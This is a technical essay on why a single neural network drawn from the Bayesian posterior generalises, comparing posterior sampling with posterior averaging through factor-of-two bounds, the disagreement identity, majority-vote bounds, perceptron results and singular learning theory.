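# Why one neural network sampled from the posterior generalises, and what the prior probabilities of the fitting functions have to do with it

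## Sampling, averaging and picking the likeliest: the question

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat". Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the right labels on a set of examples, the training set. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes the weights in many small steps that lower the error on these examples. The goal is generalisation, meaning right answers on inputs outside the training set. The usual measure is the test error, which is the fraction of new inputs, drawn from the same source as the training examples, that the network labels wrongly.

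Large networks can fit almost any set of labels, so it is puzzling that they generalise. With ten classes, 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, there are 10^60,000 ways to label all the images, and 10^10,000 of those agree with every training label. A labelling picked uniformly at random from these 10^10,000 would get about one test image in ten right. Trained networks do far better, so something must favour the labellings that generalise. One influential proposal is that this bias is already present in the network before training starts.

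### Weights, functions and the prior

The proposal depends on keeping two things apart. A weight setting is one particular choice of all the network's weights. A function is the complete table of inputs and outputs that results from it. The rule that takes each weight setting to its function is the parameter-function map, and it sends many settings to the same function. (For inputs such as images the full table would be infinite, so in experiments researchers compare functions on a finite list of inputs and count two networks as computing the same function if they agree on the whole list.)

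Engineers initialise a neural network by drawing its weights at random. The probability that the resulting network computes the function f is P(f), the prior over functions. The architecture and the distribution of the random weights implicitly determine this prior, which can be very uneven even when the distribution over weights is uniform.

Some functions can be much more probable than others even when every setting of a network's parameters is equally likely. One example is a tiny network with two inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies them by two weights, adds a third number (the bias), and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. In the comments under *Parsing Chris Mingard on neural networks*, a 2021 blog post about an Oxford researcher's work, a reader called drocta supposed that the weights and bias come uniformly from a cube centred on zero, and worked out how much of the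 cube produces each of several functions. The function that always outputs 1 takes up 13/48 of the cube, OR (1 if at least one input is 1) takes up 2/48, and AND (1 only if both inputs are 1) takes up 1/48. The constant function is therefore thirteen times as probable as AND.

Training data enter through Bayes' rule. Write S for the training set. The posterior probability of f, its probability once the data are in, is

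P(f | S) = P(S | f) × P(f) / P(S),

where P(S | f) is the probability of the training labels if f is the true rule. With noiseless labels this is 1 for a function that gets every training example right and 0 for any other. So each fitting function has posterior probability P(f)/P(S), and P(S) is the summed prior probability of all the fitting functions, or their prior mass. For two fitting functions f and g the common factor cancels:

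P(f | S) / P(g | S) = P(f) / P(g).

The posterior odds between any two fitting functions equal their prior odds. Both functions fit the data equally well, so the data rule out other functions but don't favour either one.

Suppose the little network above has to fit two examples: the inputs (1,0) and (1,1) both have the label 1. Four functions survive, and drocta's integration, carried through for all of them, gives these values:

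| Function | Output on (0,0) | Output on (0,1) | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 13/48 | 13/19 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 2/48 | 2/19 |
| Copy the first input | 0 | 0 | 2/48 | 2/19 |
| 0 only on (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 2/48 | 2/19 |

The prior mass of the fitting functions, P(S), is 19/48. We can sample from the posterior without calculating it by drawing random weights repeatedly until a set fits both examples. The resulting function has exactly the posterior distribution in the table, and the search takes 48/19 tries on average, or about two and a half. For a real dataset, P(S) is so small that the search would take impossibly long, but the procedure still defines what a random draw from the posterior means.

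### Three ways to use a posterior

There is more than one way to turn a posterior into a prediction. Suppose three functions fit the training data, with posterior probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and on some new input they output 1, 0 and 0.

One option is to use the likeliest function for every prediction, which is called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) choice. Here it gives the answer 1. Another is the posterior average, which weights each function's answer by the function's posterior probability and picks the answer with the most total weight. The answer 0 has weight 0.6 and the answer 1 has weight 0.4, so the average gives 0. The third option is a posterior sample, in which one function is drawn with its posterior probability and used for all predictions. A sample gives 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. If the right answer is 0, the likeliest function is wrong, the average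 is right, and the sample is wrong four times in ten.

On this input, the average gives a different answer from the likeliest function, because the less likely functions agree with each other and together have more probability. The average's answers across all inputs may not match those of any single fitting function, since different groups of functions can determine its answer on different inputs.

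Bayesian theory favours averaging, and researchers applied this idea to neural networks early. Neal warned in 1992 that searching for a single "optimal" set of weights can lead to overfitting, where a network matches the training examples but does badly elsewhere. The remedy was to sample many networks from the posterior and average their outputs. Much later, in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov called this averaging, or marginalisation, the key distinguishing property of a Bayesian approach. They expected it to help modern networks especially, because these networks can represent many different solutions that are plausible given the data.

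Neal contrasts the average with an optimum. A single random sample behaves differently from both. It need not be the best function in the posterior, and its predictions don't depend on what the other functions predict.

Sampling and averaging give the same result whether they are done over weight settings or over functions. Drawing a weight setting from the posterior and looking up its function yields f with probability P(f | S), and integrating over weight settings gives the same prediction as summing over functions. Picking the likeliest, however, depends on which of the two is used. In drocta's cube, no weight setting is likelier than any other, so there is none to pick, but "always 1" is the likeliest function.

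### How the question arose

Between 2018 and 2021, a group at Oxford developed the idea that ordinary training behaves much like drawing random weights until they fit the data. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) compared the posterior probability of a function under random weights with the probability that SGD ends up at that function when it trains on the same data. Based on experiments with small and medium-sized image and text datasets, they concluded that SGD is almost a Bayesian sampler.

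The proposal makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that the prior gives far more probability to simple functions than to complicated ones (simplicity bias). The second is that training finds functions roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. Louis (2024) describes a conjecture that connects them: the bias in the parameter-function map is so large that modest departures from true Bayesian sampling hardly affect which functions training finds.

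Skalse (2020), one of the group, presented the work on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, in *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*. The post starts from the observation that most functions that fit a training set generalise badly, while the ones that training finds usually generalise well. A later review of the post reduced the model to drawing one setting of the weights from their initial distribution, conditioned on the weights being optimal for the training data. The reviewer called this model "kind-of-silly" but judged it basically accurate.

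In the discussion under the post, readers compared this with Solomonoff induction. One reader doubted that most fitting functions generalise badly, since most fitting hypotheses in Solomonoff induction seem to continue a pattern sensibly. That reader was counting programs, while Skalse was counting input-output tables. Many programs compute the same table, and simple tables are computed by more programs than complex ones. Another reader noted that Solomonoff induction keeps adjusting to new data, unlike a trained network, which is one fixed function.

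Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. In its simplest form it predicts the next digit in a string of zeros and ones. It considers every hypothesis that can be written as a computer program giving probabilities for the next digit, and it assigns each program a positive prior probability, with shorter programs getting more. Its prediction is the average of all the programs' predictions, weighted by their probabilities. When the next digit arrives, the method multiplies each program's probability by the probability the program gave that digit, then rescales the results. Programs that predict badly lose probability, and a program that gave the actual digit a probability of zero is permanently excluded. No computer can run the method. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains why with an argument that goes back to the philosopher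 Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can compute a string that defeats it by always choosing a next digit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. Solomonoff's method has proven limits on its total error, and Sterkenburg notes that researchers regularly use it to help explain deep learning.

The resemblance to a network's prior is real. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) makes it explicit by giving every program of one fixed length the same prior probability. Simple functions still get a larger share of the prior, because if a rule needs only k bits of program, the remaining bits can be anything, so roughly a fraction 2^−k of all programs of that length compute it. In a network, weight settings take the place of programs, and functions that tolerate many changes to the weights get a large share of the prior. The resemblance is limited, however,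 because commenters under *Parsing Chris Mingard on neural networks* stressed that the evidence for networks shows that functions with a large share of weight space are simple, but that some simple functions have a small share. Their example was the identity function, which copies its input to its output and is surprisingly hard for an ordinary network to learn.

The difference that matters most here is that Solomonoff induction predicts by averaging over every hypothesis that fits the data, while a trained network, on the Oxford account, is one of those hypotheses picked at random. Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry touch on this in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, an edited group chat whose participants go by first names. Kaarel thought it would be silly to replace Solomonoff's mixture with the single simplest program that fits. This is an objection to picking the likeliest hypothesis,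 and it leaves open how well a random pick would do. Kaarel also suggested that a trained network may contain many small computations whose outputs it adds together, in which case a single network would already do some averaging. This was speculation based on networks that learn simple algebraic operations, and Kaarel offered it as an analogy to work out further.

### What needs an answer

If a trained network is roughly a posterior sample, and the theory recommends the posterior average, how much would averaging reduce the expected test error? In *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, Bushnaq says that SGD should at best match full Bayesian updating. Other people have reported experiments in which SGD does beat it. One reader of the 2020 post raised this as an objection to Skalse, arguing that if training works because it is Bayesian, making it more Bayesian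 should make it work better. Skalse replied that SGD could roughly follow the prior and still add some useful bias of its own.

If the gap is small, a natural explanation is that the fitting functions have similar prior probabilities. By the odds formula, their posterior probabilities would then be similar too, and it might seem to make little difference which one is sampled. Whether this explains the success of sampling is less clear, because the claim that all hypotheses consistent with the data are equally likely may be true of weight settings but badly wrong about functions. In drocta's cube, every weight setting that fits has the same prior density by construction, yet of the four functions that fit the two examples, one is six and a half times as probable as each of the others. Whether the fitting functions have similar prior probabilities therefore depends on the parameter-function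 map, and can't be assumed from equal densities over the weights.

We can also try to reason in the opposite direction, from the success of single networks in practice to the shape of the prior. That success might show that the prior is nearly flat across the fitting functions, or that it is steep enough for a few of them to hold most of the probability. Or it might show little about how steep the prior is, and only indicate how much of the probability belongs to functions that generalise.

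## How much a single sample can lose to the average

For the two-input network described above, the fitting functions that output 1 hold 15/19 of the posterior probability on each of the two inputs outside the training set, (0,0) and (0,1), and those that output 0 hold 4/19. The posterior average therefore predicts 1 on both inputs. If the true function comes from the same prior as the network's functions, the average is wrong on each input with probability 4/19, or 21%, while a single posterior sample is wrong 33% of the time. Under that assumption, the gap for yes/no labels can hardly be larger than these twelve percentage points.

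### Yes/no labels

*Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning* (Haussler, Kearns and Schapire, 1994) derives the general rule, assuming noiseless labels and a target drawn from the prior. On a new input, the fitting functions that output 1 have some total posterior probability p. Because the target is one of the fitting functions and was drawn from the prior, p is also the probability that the right answer is 1.

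The average gives the more probable answer, so it errs with probability

min(p, 1 − p).

A sample outputs 1 with probability p, and the right answer is 1 with probability p, independently of the sample. The sample errs if it outputs 1 when the right answer is 0, which has probability p(1 − p), or the other way round, which has the same probability. Its total probability of error is

2p(1 − p).

With p = 0.9, the average is wrong 10% of the time, while the sample is wrong 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time.

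The factor-of-two theorem follows in a line. Write m for the smaller of p and 1 − p. The average errs with probability m and the sample with probability 2m(1 − m). Since 1 − m lies between one half and one, the sample's probability of error lies between m and 2m. This is true on every input, so it is also true of the test error over all inputs:

average's error ≤ sample's error ≤ 2 × average's error.

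The sample's error is 2(1 − m) times the average's. This ratio approaches two where the posterior is nearly certain, but both errors are tiny there. With m = 0.001, the average errs 0.1% of the time and the sample just under 0.2%. Where the posterior is split evenly, the ratio is one because both do no better than chance. The difference between the errors is m(1 − 2m), which peaks at m = 1/4, where the average errs 25% of the time and the sample 37.5%. Under these assumptions, the gap therefore never exceeds 12.5 percentage points.

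The most likely function has no such guarantee, and Haussler and colleagues warn that it may predict quite poorly. Suppose one function has posterior probability 2% and 98 others have 1% each, and on some input the 98 output 1 while the most likely function outputs 0. The average is wrong on that input with probability 2%, a sample with probability 3.9%, and the most likely function with probability 98%. A sample is safer than the most likely function because it is usually one of the 98.

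### More classes and more samples

With more than two classes, the average picks the class with the largest posterior probability and errs with probability 1 minus that probability. A single sampled network picks each class with its posterior probability, and the correct class has the same distribution. The two therefore match with probability equal to the sum of the squared posterior probabilities, and the sampled network errs with probability 1 minus that sum.

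*Variations on a Theme by Liu, Cuff, and Verdú* (Bhatt, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a student who thinks the answers A, B, C and D to a test question have probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Choosing D is wrong 60% of the time. Choosing at random with these probabilities is wrong 1 − (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16) = 70% of the time.

The factor of two holds for any number of classes. If the sample and the right answer differ, at least one of them must differ from the most probable class. Each does so with a probability equal to the average's error, so the chance that one or the other does is at most twice that. Bhatt and colleagues trace the result to a 1967 theorem of Cover and Hart about classifiers that copy the label of the nearest training example, and the same theorem gives a sharper limit. If the average's error is E and there are K classes, a sample's error is at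 most

2E × (1 − K × E / (2(K − 1))).

For ten classes and an average that errs 10% of the time, a sample errs at most 18.9% of the time.

Taking the majority answer of a few samples recovers much of the loss. When p = 0.9, the majority answer of three independent samples is wrong 12.2% of the time, compared with 18% for one sample and 10% for the full average. The worst-case guarantee improves more slowly. Bhatt and colleagues show that the most common answer among three samples is wrong at most 1.53 times as often as the full average, and that with five samples the bound is 1.50 times.

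A similar bound holds if training only approximates a posterior draw. The error is then at most twice the average's error, plus twice the expected total variation distance between the sampler's distribution of answers and the posterior's. (Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes.) A small departure from the posterior therefore raises the bound only slightly.

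### Numerical predictions and probabilities

When labels are numbers, the usual score is the squared error, and the best single prediction is the posterior mean. Suppose half of the posterior probability is on functions that predict 10 for some input and half is on functions that predict 20. The average predicts 15 and is always off by 5, so its squared error is 25. A sample is right half of the time and off by 10 the other half, so its expected squared error is 50.

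A single sample's expected squared error is exactly twice the posterior mean's whenever the posterior has a finite, nonzero variance V. The target and the sample each differ from the posterior mean by independent random amounts with variance V. The posterior mean's expected squared error is therefore V, and the sample's is 2V. *The committee machine* (2018) derives this relation for a two-layer network. Bhatt and colleagues extend it to the mean of N samples, whose expected squared error is 1 + 1/N times the posterior mean's, or 10% higher for ten samples.

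Label noise shrinks the ratio because it adds the same amount to both errors. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) shows that with Gaussian noise, the factor of two applies only to the error above the noise level. If the noise in the example had a variance of 100, the average would have an error of 125 and the sample 150, so the sample would be 20% worse.

For absolute error, the best prediction is the posterior median, and the ratio is between one and two. The proof for many classes also works here, because it uses only the triangle inequality. The distance from the sample to the target is at most the distance from the sample to the median plus the distance from the median to the target.

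The factor of two does not hold for the logarithmic loss, a standard score for probabilistic predictions, defined as minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the right answer. With p = 0.9 and logarithms to base 2, the average has a loss of 0.15 bits if the right answer is 1 and 3.32 bits if it is 0, so its expected loss is 0.47 bits. A sample that gives its own answer a probability of 1 is wrong 18% of the time, and its loss is then infinite because it gave the right answer a probability of 0.

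If the functions are less than fully confident, a sample's expected loss is finite, but it still grows without limit as their confidence approaches 1. It is about 1.8 bits if every function gives its own answer a probability of 0.999, and about 3.6 bits at 0.999999. The average's loss stays near 0.47 bits throughout, because the functions that disagree always leave some probability on the other answer. The gap between single networks and averages can therefore be very different for accuracy and for logarithmic loss.

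### The target as one more sample

In the derivation for yes/no labels, the target and the sample were interchangeable: each output 1 with probability p, independently of the other. Replacing the target with a second posterior sample therefore changes nothing, which gives the disagreement identity:

expected error of a sample = disagreement between two independent samples.

The right-hand side doesn't involve the true labels. The identity holds for any number of classes, and in the two-input network both sides equal 33%.

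Statistical physicists call this general principle the Nishimori identity. *Fundamental limits of overparametrized shallow neural networks for supervised learning* (2023) states that, for any bounded quantity that depends on the data, the target and some posterior samples, replacing the target with one more posterior sample leaves the expected value the same. The proof uses only Bayes' rule. *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* (2026) calls the target the "teacher" and a posterior sample a "student". In that setting, the identity implies that a student is statistically exactly as similar to the teacher as it is to another student.

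Together with the factor-of-two theorem, this means the average's error is between half the disagreement and the full disagreement. A single sample's error exceeds the average's by at most half the disagreement.

The identity can also hold without a target from the prior. In experiments, two networks trained on the same data often disagree with each other at a rate close to their test error. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) explains the match by calibration. A collection of networks is calibrated if, among the cases where a fraction q of the networks give some answer, that answer is right a fraction q of the time. On those inputs, the right labels then have the same distribution as the answer of a randomly chosen network, so a network disagrees with the right labels as often as it disagrees with another network.

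Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, shortened the proof to a few lines and showed how it depends on calibration. In one of their examples, the right label is A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, but the model gives A a probability of only 0.2. A label drawn from the model's probabilities is right with probability 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 38%. Two such labels agree with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 68%. They therefore disagree 32% of the time, but each is wrong 62% of the time. The average always answers B, because the model gives B a probability of 0.8, and is wrong 70% of the time, so here it does worse than a single sample.

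Kirsch and Gal also found that collections of trained networks become less calibrated as their members disagree more. The identity is therefore least reliable on difficult or unfamiliar data, where an error estimate without labels would be most useful. Checking the calibration on such data requires labels, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

### When the target is fixed

Nobody draws the labels of a real dataset from a network's prior. There is one target, while the factor-of-two theorem describes an average over many possible targets. In the two-input network we can list them all:

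| Target | Posterior probability | Average's error on the two new inputs | Sample's expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 13/19 | 0% | 21% |
| OR | 2/19 | 50% | 50% |
| 0 only on (0,1) | 2/19 | 50% | 50% |
| Copy the first input | 2/19 | 100% | 79% |

Weighting the rows by their posterior probabilities gives the overall errors of 21% and 33%. All of the average's advantage comes from the first row. If the target is "copy the first input", most of the posterior probability is on functions that are wrong on both new inputs, but a sample still has some chance of being a function that is right.

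Laviolette and Marchand (2005), in *PAC-Bayes Risk Bounds for Sample-Compressed Gibbs Classifiers*, give a short argument for how far the average can fall behind. For yes/no labels the average is a weighted majority vote. Let w be the total weight of the functions that are wrong on some input. A sample errs there with probability w. The vote errs only if w is at least one half, so wherever the vote errs, a sample errs at least half of the time. Averaging over inputs gives

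vote's error ≤ 2 × sample's error,

whatever the target is. The factor of two now limits how much worse the average can be.

A simple case comes close to this limit. Suppose one function has posterior probability 0.49 and is always right, while the other functions, which together have probability 0.51, are all wrong on the same 20% of inputs and right elsewhere. The vote is then wrong on 20% of inputs, and a single sample is wrong on 0.51 × 20% = 10.2% of inputs on average.

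This possibility affects theoretical guarantees. Haussler and colleagues also derived limits on error that hold for every target among the functions considered, and the limit for the average is twice the limit for a sample. PAC-Bayesian theory, which uses a randomly drawn function's training error to bound its test error, has the same difficulty. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) notes that one of the most classical ways to bound a vote's error is to bound a random function's error and then convert the result. These are only upper limits, so an average with a weaker guarantee may still predict better than a sample.

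*When are ensembles really effective?* (2023) calls the cases that reach the factor of two pathological and excludes them with a condition called competence. Roughly, close votes must go the right way at least as often as the wrong way. Under this condition, the vote errs no more often than its members do on average. The 51–49 case violates the condition because every close vote goes the wrong way. A target drawn from the posterior satisfies it on average, because a 51–49 vote is then right 51% of the time. Competence is a much weaker assumption than such a target, so it is more plausible for real networks, but *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) describes simple cases in which it fails.

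### When errors are independent

For a fixed target, a single sample's error rate can be much more than twice the average's. Take five equally weighted functions, each wrong on 20% of inputs, with independent errors. Their majority vote is wrong only when at least three of them are wrong, which happens on 5.8% of inputs. With 25 such functions, the vote is wrong on about 0.04% of inputs, while a single sample is still wrong on 20%.

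The ratio of a single sample's error to the majority vote's error has no upper limit. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, point to the extreme case in which, on each input, functions with slightly less than half of the posterior weight are wrong. The vote then makes no errors, while a single sampled function does little better on average than a coin flip.

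This doesn't contradict the theorem of Haussler and colleagues, because the target in these cases is unlike a posterior sample. Two samples from the 25 functions disagree on 31% of inputs, but each function disagrees with the target on only 20%. The vote gets closer to the target by cancelling the functions' separate errors.

Germain and colleagues turn the comparison between error and disagreement into a limit on the vote, which they call the C-bound. Define the margin on an input as the weight of the functions that are right minus the weight of those that are wrong, or 1 − 2w. The vote errs when the margin is zero or negative (they count ties as errors). If R is a sample's error and D is the disagreement, the mean of the margin over inputs is 1 − 2R and the mean of its square is 1 − 2D. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a quantity with a given mean and variance can fall far below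 its mean. Applied to the margin, it gives, for R below one half,

vote's error ≤ 1 − (1 − 2R)² / (1 − 2D).

At a fixed R, more disagreement makes the limit smaller. For the 25 functions above, R is 0.2 and D is 0.307, so the C-bound is 6.6%. Using twice the sample's error as the limit would give 40%. The true figure of 0.04% is far below both, but the C-bound at least reflects the fact that the errors cancel.

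Germain and colleagues checked how well the C-bound tracks the real error of votes. They ran AdaBoost, which builds a weighted vote out of very simple rules, on several standard datasets and measured 20 successive votes on each. The vote's test error had an almost linear relation to the C-bound, which combines a random rule's error with the disagreement between rules. It had no clear relation to either quantity alone.

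Another approach uses the joint error, the probability that two random functions are both wrong on the same input. *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (2021) splits a sample's error into the joint error plus half the disagreement. Where the vote errs, a random function is wrong with probability at least one half, so two are both wrong with probability at least one quarter. The vote's error is therefore at most four times the joint error, whatever the disagreement. For the 25 functions this gives 18.6%, a looser limit than the C-bound, but one that is easier to use in practice. *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2021) explains that bounds like the C-bound are awkward to estimate from data and to minimise because of their denominator. The 2025 textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* bases its guarantee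 for votes on the joint error.

The C-bound also shows that we learn little from finding that error and disagreement are equal. If R = D, the bound reduces to 2R, the same limit as before. In the 51–49 case, the disagreement is 10.0% and a sample's error is 10.2%, yet the vote errs about twice as often as a sample.

### How the disagreement is spread over inputs

Even when the target does come from the posterior, the rate at which two samples disagree doesn't determine how much more often a single sample errs than the average. If the fitting functions split 90–10 on every new input, two samples disagree 18% of the time and a sample errs 18% of the time, while the average errs 10% of the time, eight percentage points less. If the functions are instead unanimous on 64% of new inputs and split evenly on the other 36%, both rates are still 18%, but the average also errs 18% of the time, because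 a majority vote does no better than a single sample on an even split.

With a fixed target, how much a sample loses to the average also depends on which side of each split is right. If the 90% are right on every input, the average makes no errors and a sample errs 10% of the time.

These calculations depend on the prior only through the total posterior probability of the functions that give each answer. If one function has 90% of the posterior probability and all the others give the opposite answer on some input, the average and a single sample each have the same chance of error on that input as they would if a thousand equally probable functions split 900 to 100.

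## The gap in models that can be solved exactly

In a few models, researchers have calculated the error of both a posterior sample and the posterior average as functions of the amount of training data. The simplest is the perceptron, a single threshold unit that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose one perceptron learns from another's answers, with α training examples per weight, where α is large. Györgyi and Tishby calculated in 1990 that a posterior sample, which is a random perceptron that fits the training examples, misclassifies a fraction of about 0.62/α of new inputs. Opper and Haussler found in 1991 that the posterior average misclassifies about 0.44/α. The sample therefore makes about 41% more errors than the average and needs about 41% more examples to reach the same error.

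### One threshold unit learning from another

Only the direction of a perceptron's weight vector matters, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the sign of the weighted sum. The prior is uniform over directions, the target comes from this prior, and the inputs also point in random directions. Two perceptrons whose weight vectors are separated by an angle θ disagree on a fraction θ/π of inputs.

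With many weights, almost any two posterior samples are at nearly the same angle. Let q be the cosine of this angle, taking all weight vectors to have length 1. The target is exchangeable with a posterior sample, so it is at the same angle to a sample, and a sample's error is

arccos(q)/π.

The average turns out to be a perceptron too. On a new input, the weighted sums of the fitting perceptrons follow a bell curve, centred on the sum that their mean weight vector produces. The majority therefore gives the same answer as this mean vector, which is the centre of mass of the fitting region. The centre has length √q, and its inner product with the target is q. The cosine of the angle between them is thus q/√q = √q, and the average's error is

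arccos(√q)/π.

The square root of two comes from Pythagoras' theorem. Once the fitting region is small, the target and a sample are each a distance s from the centre, where s² = 1 − q. Their directions from the centre are independent, and independent directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. The sample is therefore √2 × s from the target, while the centre is s from it. For small angles the error is proportional to distance, so the errors are √2 × s/π for the sample and s/π for the centre. Squared error is proportional to the square of the distance, so the same geometry gives the factor of two found earlier for numerical predictions.

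The constants follow from how fast s shrinks. With d weights, the volume of the fitting region is proportional to s^d. A new example narrows the region only if some fitting perceptrons get its label wrong, and the chance of a substantial split among them is proportional to s. The logarithm of the volume falls on average by c × s per example, where a numerical calculation of the information in a label gives c ≈ 0.72. Since each example raises α by 1/d, this means

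ds/dα = −c × s²,

and for large α the solution is s = 1/(cα). The average's error is then 1/(0.72πα) = 0.44/α, and multiplying by √2 gives 0.62/α for a sample. Both published constants are correct.

For smaller α, the value of q comes from the replica method, a technique of statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. Solving its equation numerically gives these errors:

| Examples per weight | q | Sample's error | Average's error | Ratio |
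|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 0.50 | 33.3% | 25.0% | 1.33 |
| 4.0 | 0.90 | 14.4% | 10.2% | 1.40 |
| 13.8 | 0.99 | 4.5% | 3.2% | 1.41 |

The difference between the errors peaks at about nine percentage points, near 0.61 examples per weight. Their ratio never gets close to two, because much of the error comes from inputs on which the fitting perceptrons are fairly evenly split.

### One well-chosen weight vector

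The centre of mass is itself one of the perceptrons that fit the training data. Each training example requires the weight vector to be on one side of a plane, and if every vector in a collection is on that side, so is their mean. The centre's prior density is no higher than that of the other fitting perceptrons, but its position gives it the same error as the posterior average. A single network therefore has the extra error from sampling only if it is chosen at random.

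Ordinary training methods can find weight vectors that are almost as good. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) proved a formula for the error of classifiers that minimise a convex loss plus a penalty on large weights. Aubin and colleagues found that, with a tuned penalty, logistic and hinge regression came extremely close to the lowest possible error, and their errors fell at the optimal rate as α grew. Both methods penalise examples close to the decision boundary, which favours weight vectors well inside the fitting region. Ridge regression, which fits the labels as if they were numbers, did poorly. The paper also gives a loss and a penalty that provably reach the optimal error.

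Averaging the weights doesn't work in general for networks with several layers. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged, so every network has copies elsewhere in weight space. The mean of a network and such a copy has two identical hidden units and usually computes a different function. So the fitting region is generally not convex, and its centre may not fit the data.

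### When many weight settings give one function

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning in models where many weight settings give the same function. The model and the target stay fixed while the number of training examples n grows. The error is the expected logarithmic loss minus the lowest value the model can reach, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Under this loss, a sample can do arbitrarily worse than the average, as the earlier examples with very confident functions showed. But with enough data, different samples give each outcome similar probabilities, and the comparison between a sample and the average becomes regular.

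Two numbers determine the result. The first is the learning coefficient λ, which describes how much of the prior lies close to the target. As ε approaches zero, the prior probability of an excess loss below ε shrinks like ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. A small λ means many weight settings are nearly as good as the best.

The second is the singular fluctuation ν, which measures how much posterior samples still differ in ways that affect their predictions. For each training example, the log probability given to the observed outcome has some variance across posterior samples. For large n, ν is half the expected sum of these variances.

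Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, proved that for the ordinary posterior, at temperature one, the expected excess errors are approximately

average: λ/n

sample: (λ + ν)/n.

The gap is ν/n. It arises because, when numbers vary only a little, the logarithm of their average exceeds the average of their logarithms by about half the variance of the logarithms. On a typical training example, this difference is ν/n. Watanabe showed that, to this order, the gap is the same on new data as on the training data, so it can be estimated without a test set.

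Ordinary models, in which each function has one weight setting and every weight affects the predictions, have λ = ν = d/2. For example, suppose we estimate the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, so that d = 1. Under a flat prior, the posterior is centred on the mean of the data and has variance 1/n. The excess loss is half the squared distance from the true mean. For the centre of the posterior, that squared distance averages 1/n, so the excess averages 1/(2n). Averaging predictions over the posterior gives the same excess, to this order. A single sample adds its own variance of 1/n, which doubles the average excess to 1/n. With d such parameters, the excess is d/(2n) for the posterior average and d/n for a sample. For ten parameters and 1,000 examples, these are 0.005 and 0.010 nats.

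In an ordinary model, a well-chosen single setting also avoids this extra loss. Watanabe's formulas also cover posteriors at other temperatures, which raise the likelihood to a power β before applying Bayes' rule. In an ordinary model, the average's excess stays at d/(2n) for every β, while a sample's is (1 + 1/β) × d/(2n). The sample's excess is therefore 100% larger than the average's at β = 1, but only 50% larger at β = 2. As β grows, the sample approaches the setting that maximises the likelihood, and the difference disappears. Relying on a single setting is less reliable in singular models. Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku (2025), in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models*, cite earlier work showing that the Bayesian average has a smaller loss in these models than either the maximum-likelihood setting or the MAP setting.

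λ and ν can differ even in a very small network. Take one with an input x, a hidden unit with weight a, and two outputs with weights b₁ and b₂, so that the outputs are a × b₁ × x and a × b₂ × x. The target for both is zero, observed with noise. If a is zero, the network matches the target whatever b₁ and b₂ are. The share of weight space with an excess loss below ε is then proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2, compared with 1 for a model that sets the two slopes freely. Calculating the posterior variance numerically, with inputs and noise of variance 1, gives ν ≈ 0.70.

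| Model | λ | ν | Average's excess error | Sample's excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two free slopes | 1 | 1 | 1/n | 2/n |
| Small network | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5/n | 1.2/n |

The network's prior strongly favours functions near zero, and the target here is zero, so a single sample and the posterior average both have lower errors than in the model with free slopes. The average's error falls by a larger factor, which raises the ratio of the sample's error to the average's from 2 to 2.4. The ratio can exceed two because the target is fixed at a function that the prior favours. A concentrated prior can therefore greatly reduce a single sample's error while increasing the ratio of that error to the average's.

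### What is known of the singular fluctuation

For large networks, λ is better understood than ν. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds on λ for networks with one hidden layer and compares them with known values. For linear networks of this kind, the bound equals the exact value in three of the four cases identified in earlier work. No similar set of results exists for ν. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), the mathematician Daniel Murfet said that ν was much less understood and that researchers lacked bounds on it. Researchers can estimate ν by sampling, but they have few exact values to check the estimates against.

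Plummer (2025), in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, estimated ν in two simpler singular models: a mixture of two normal distributions and a linear regression with restricted rank. In the mixture, with 200 training points, the estimate fell smoothly as the posterior became colder, and it tracked the uncertainty about how many points belonged to each component.

Plummer identifies ν with specific heat, a measure of energy fluctuations in physics, by equating the sum of the variances for individual examples with the variance of their total. This is wrong because it leaves out the covariances. In the normal-mean model above, the sum of the variances is about 1 while the variance of the total is 1/2, so the identity would halve ν. The numerical estimates use the sum of the variances, so this error doesn't affect them.

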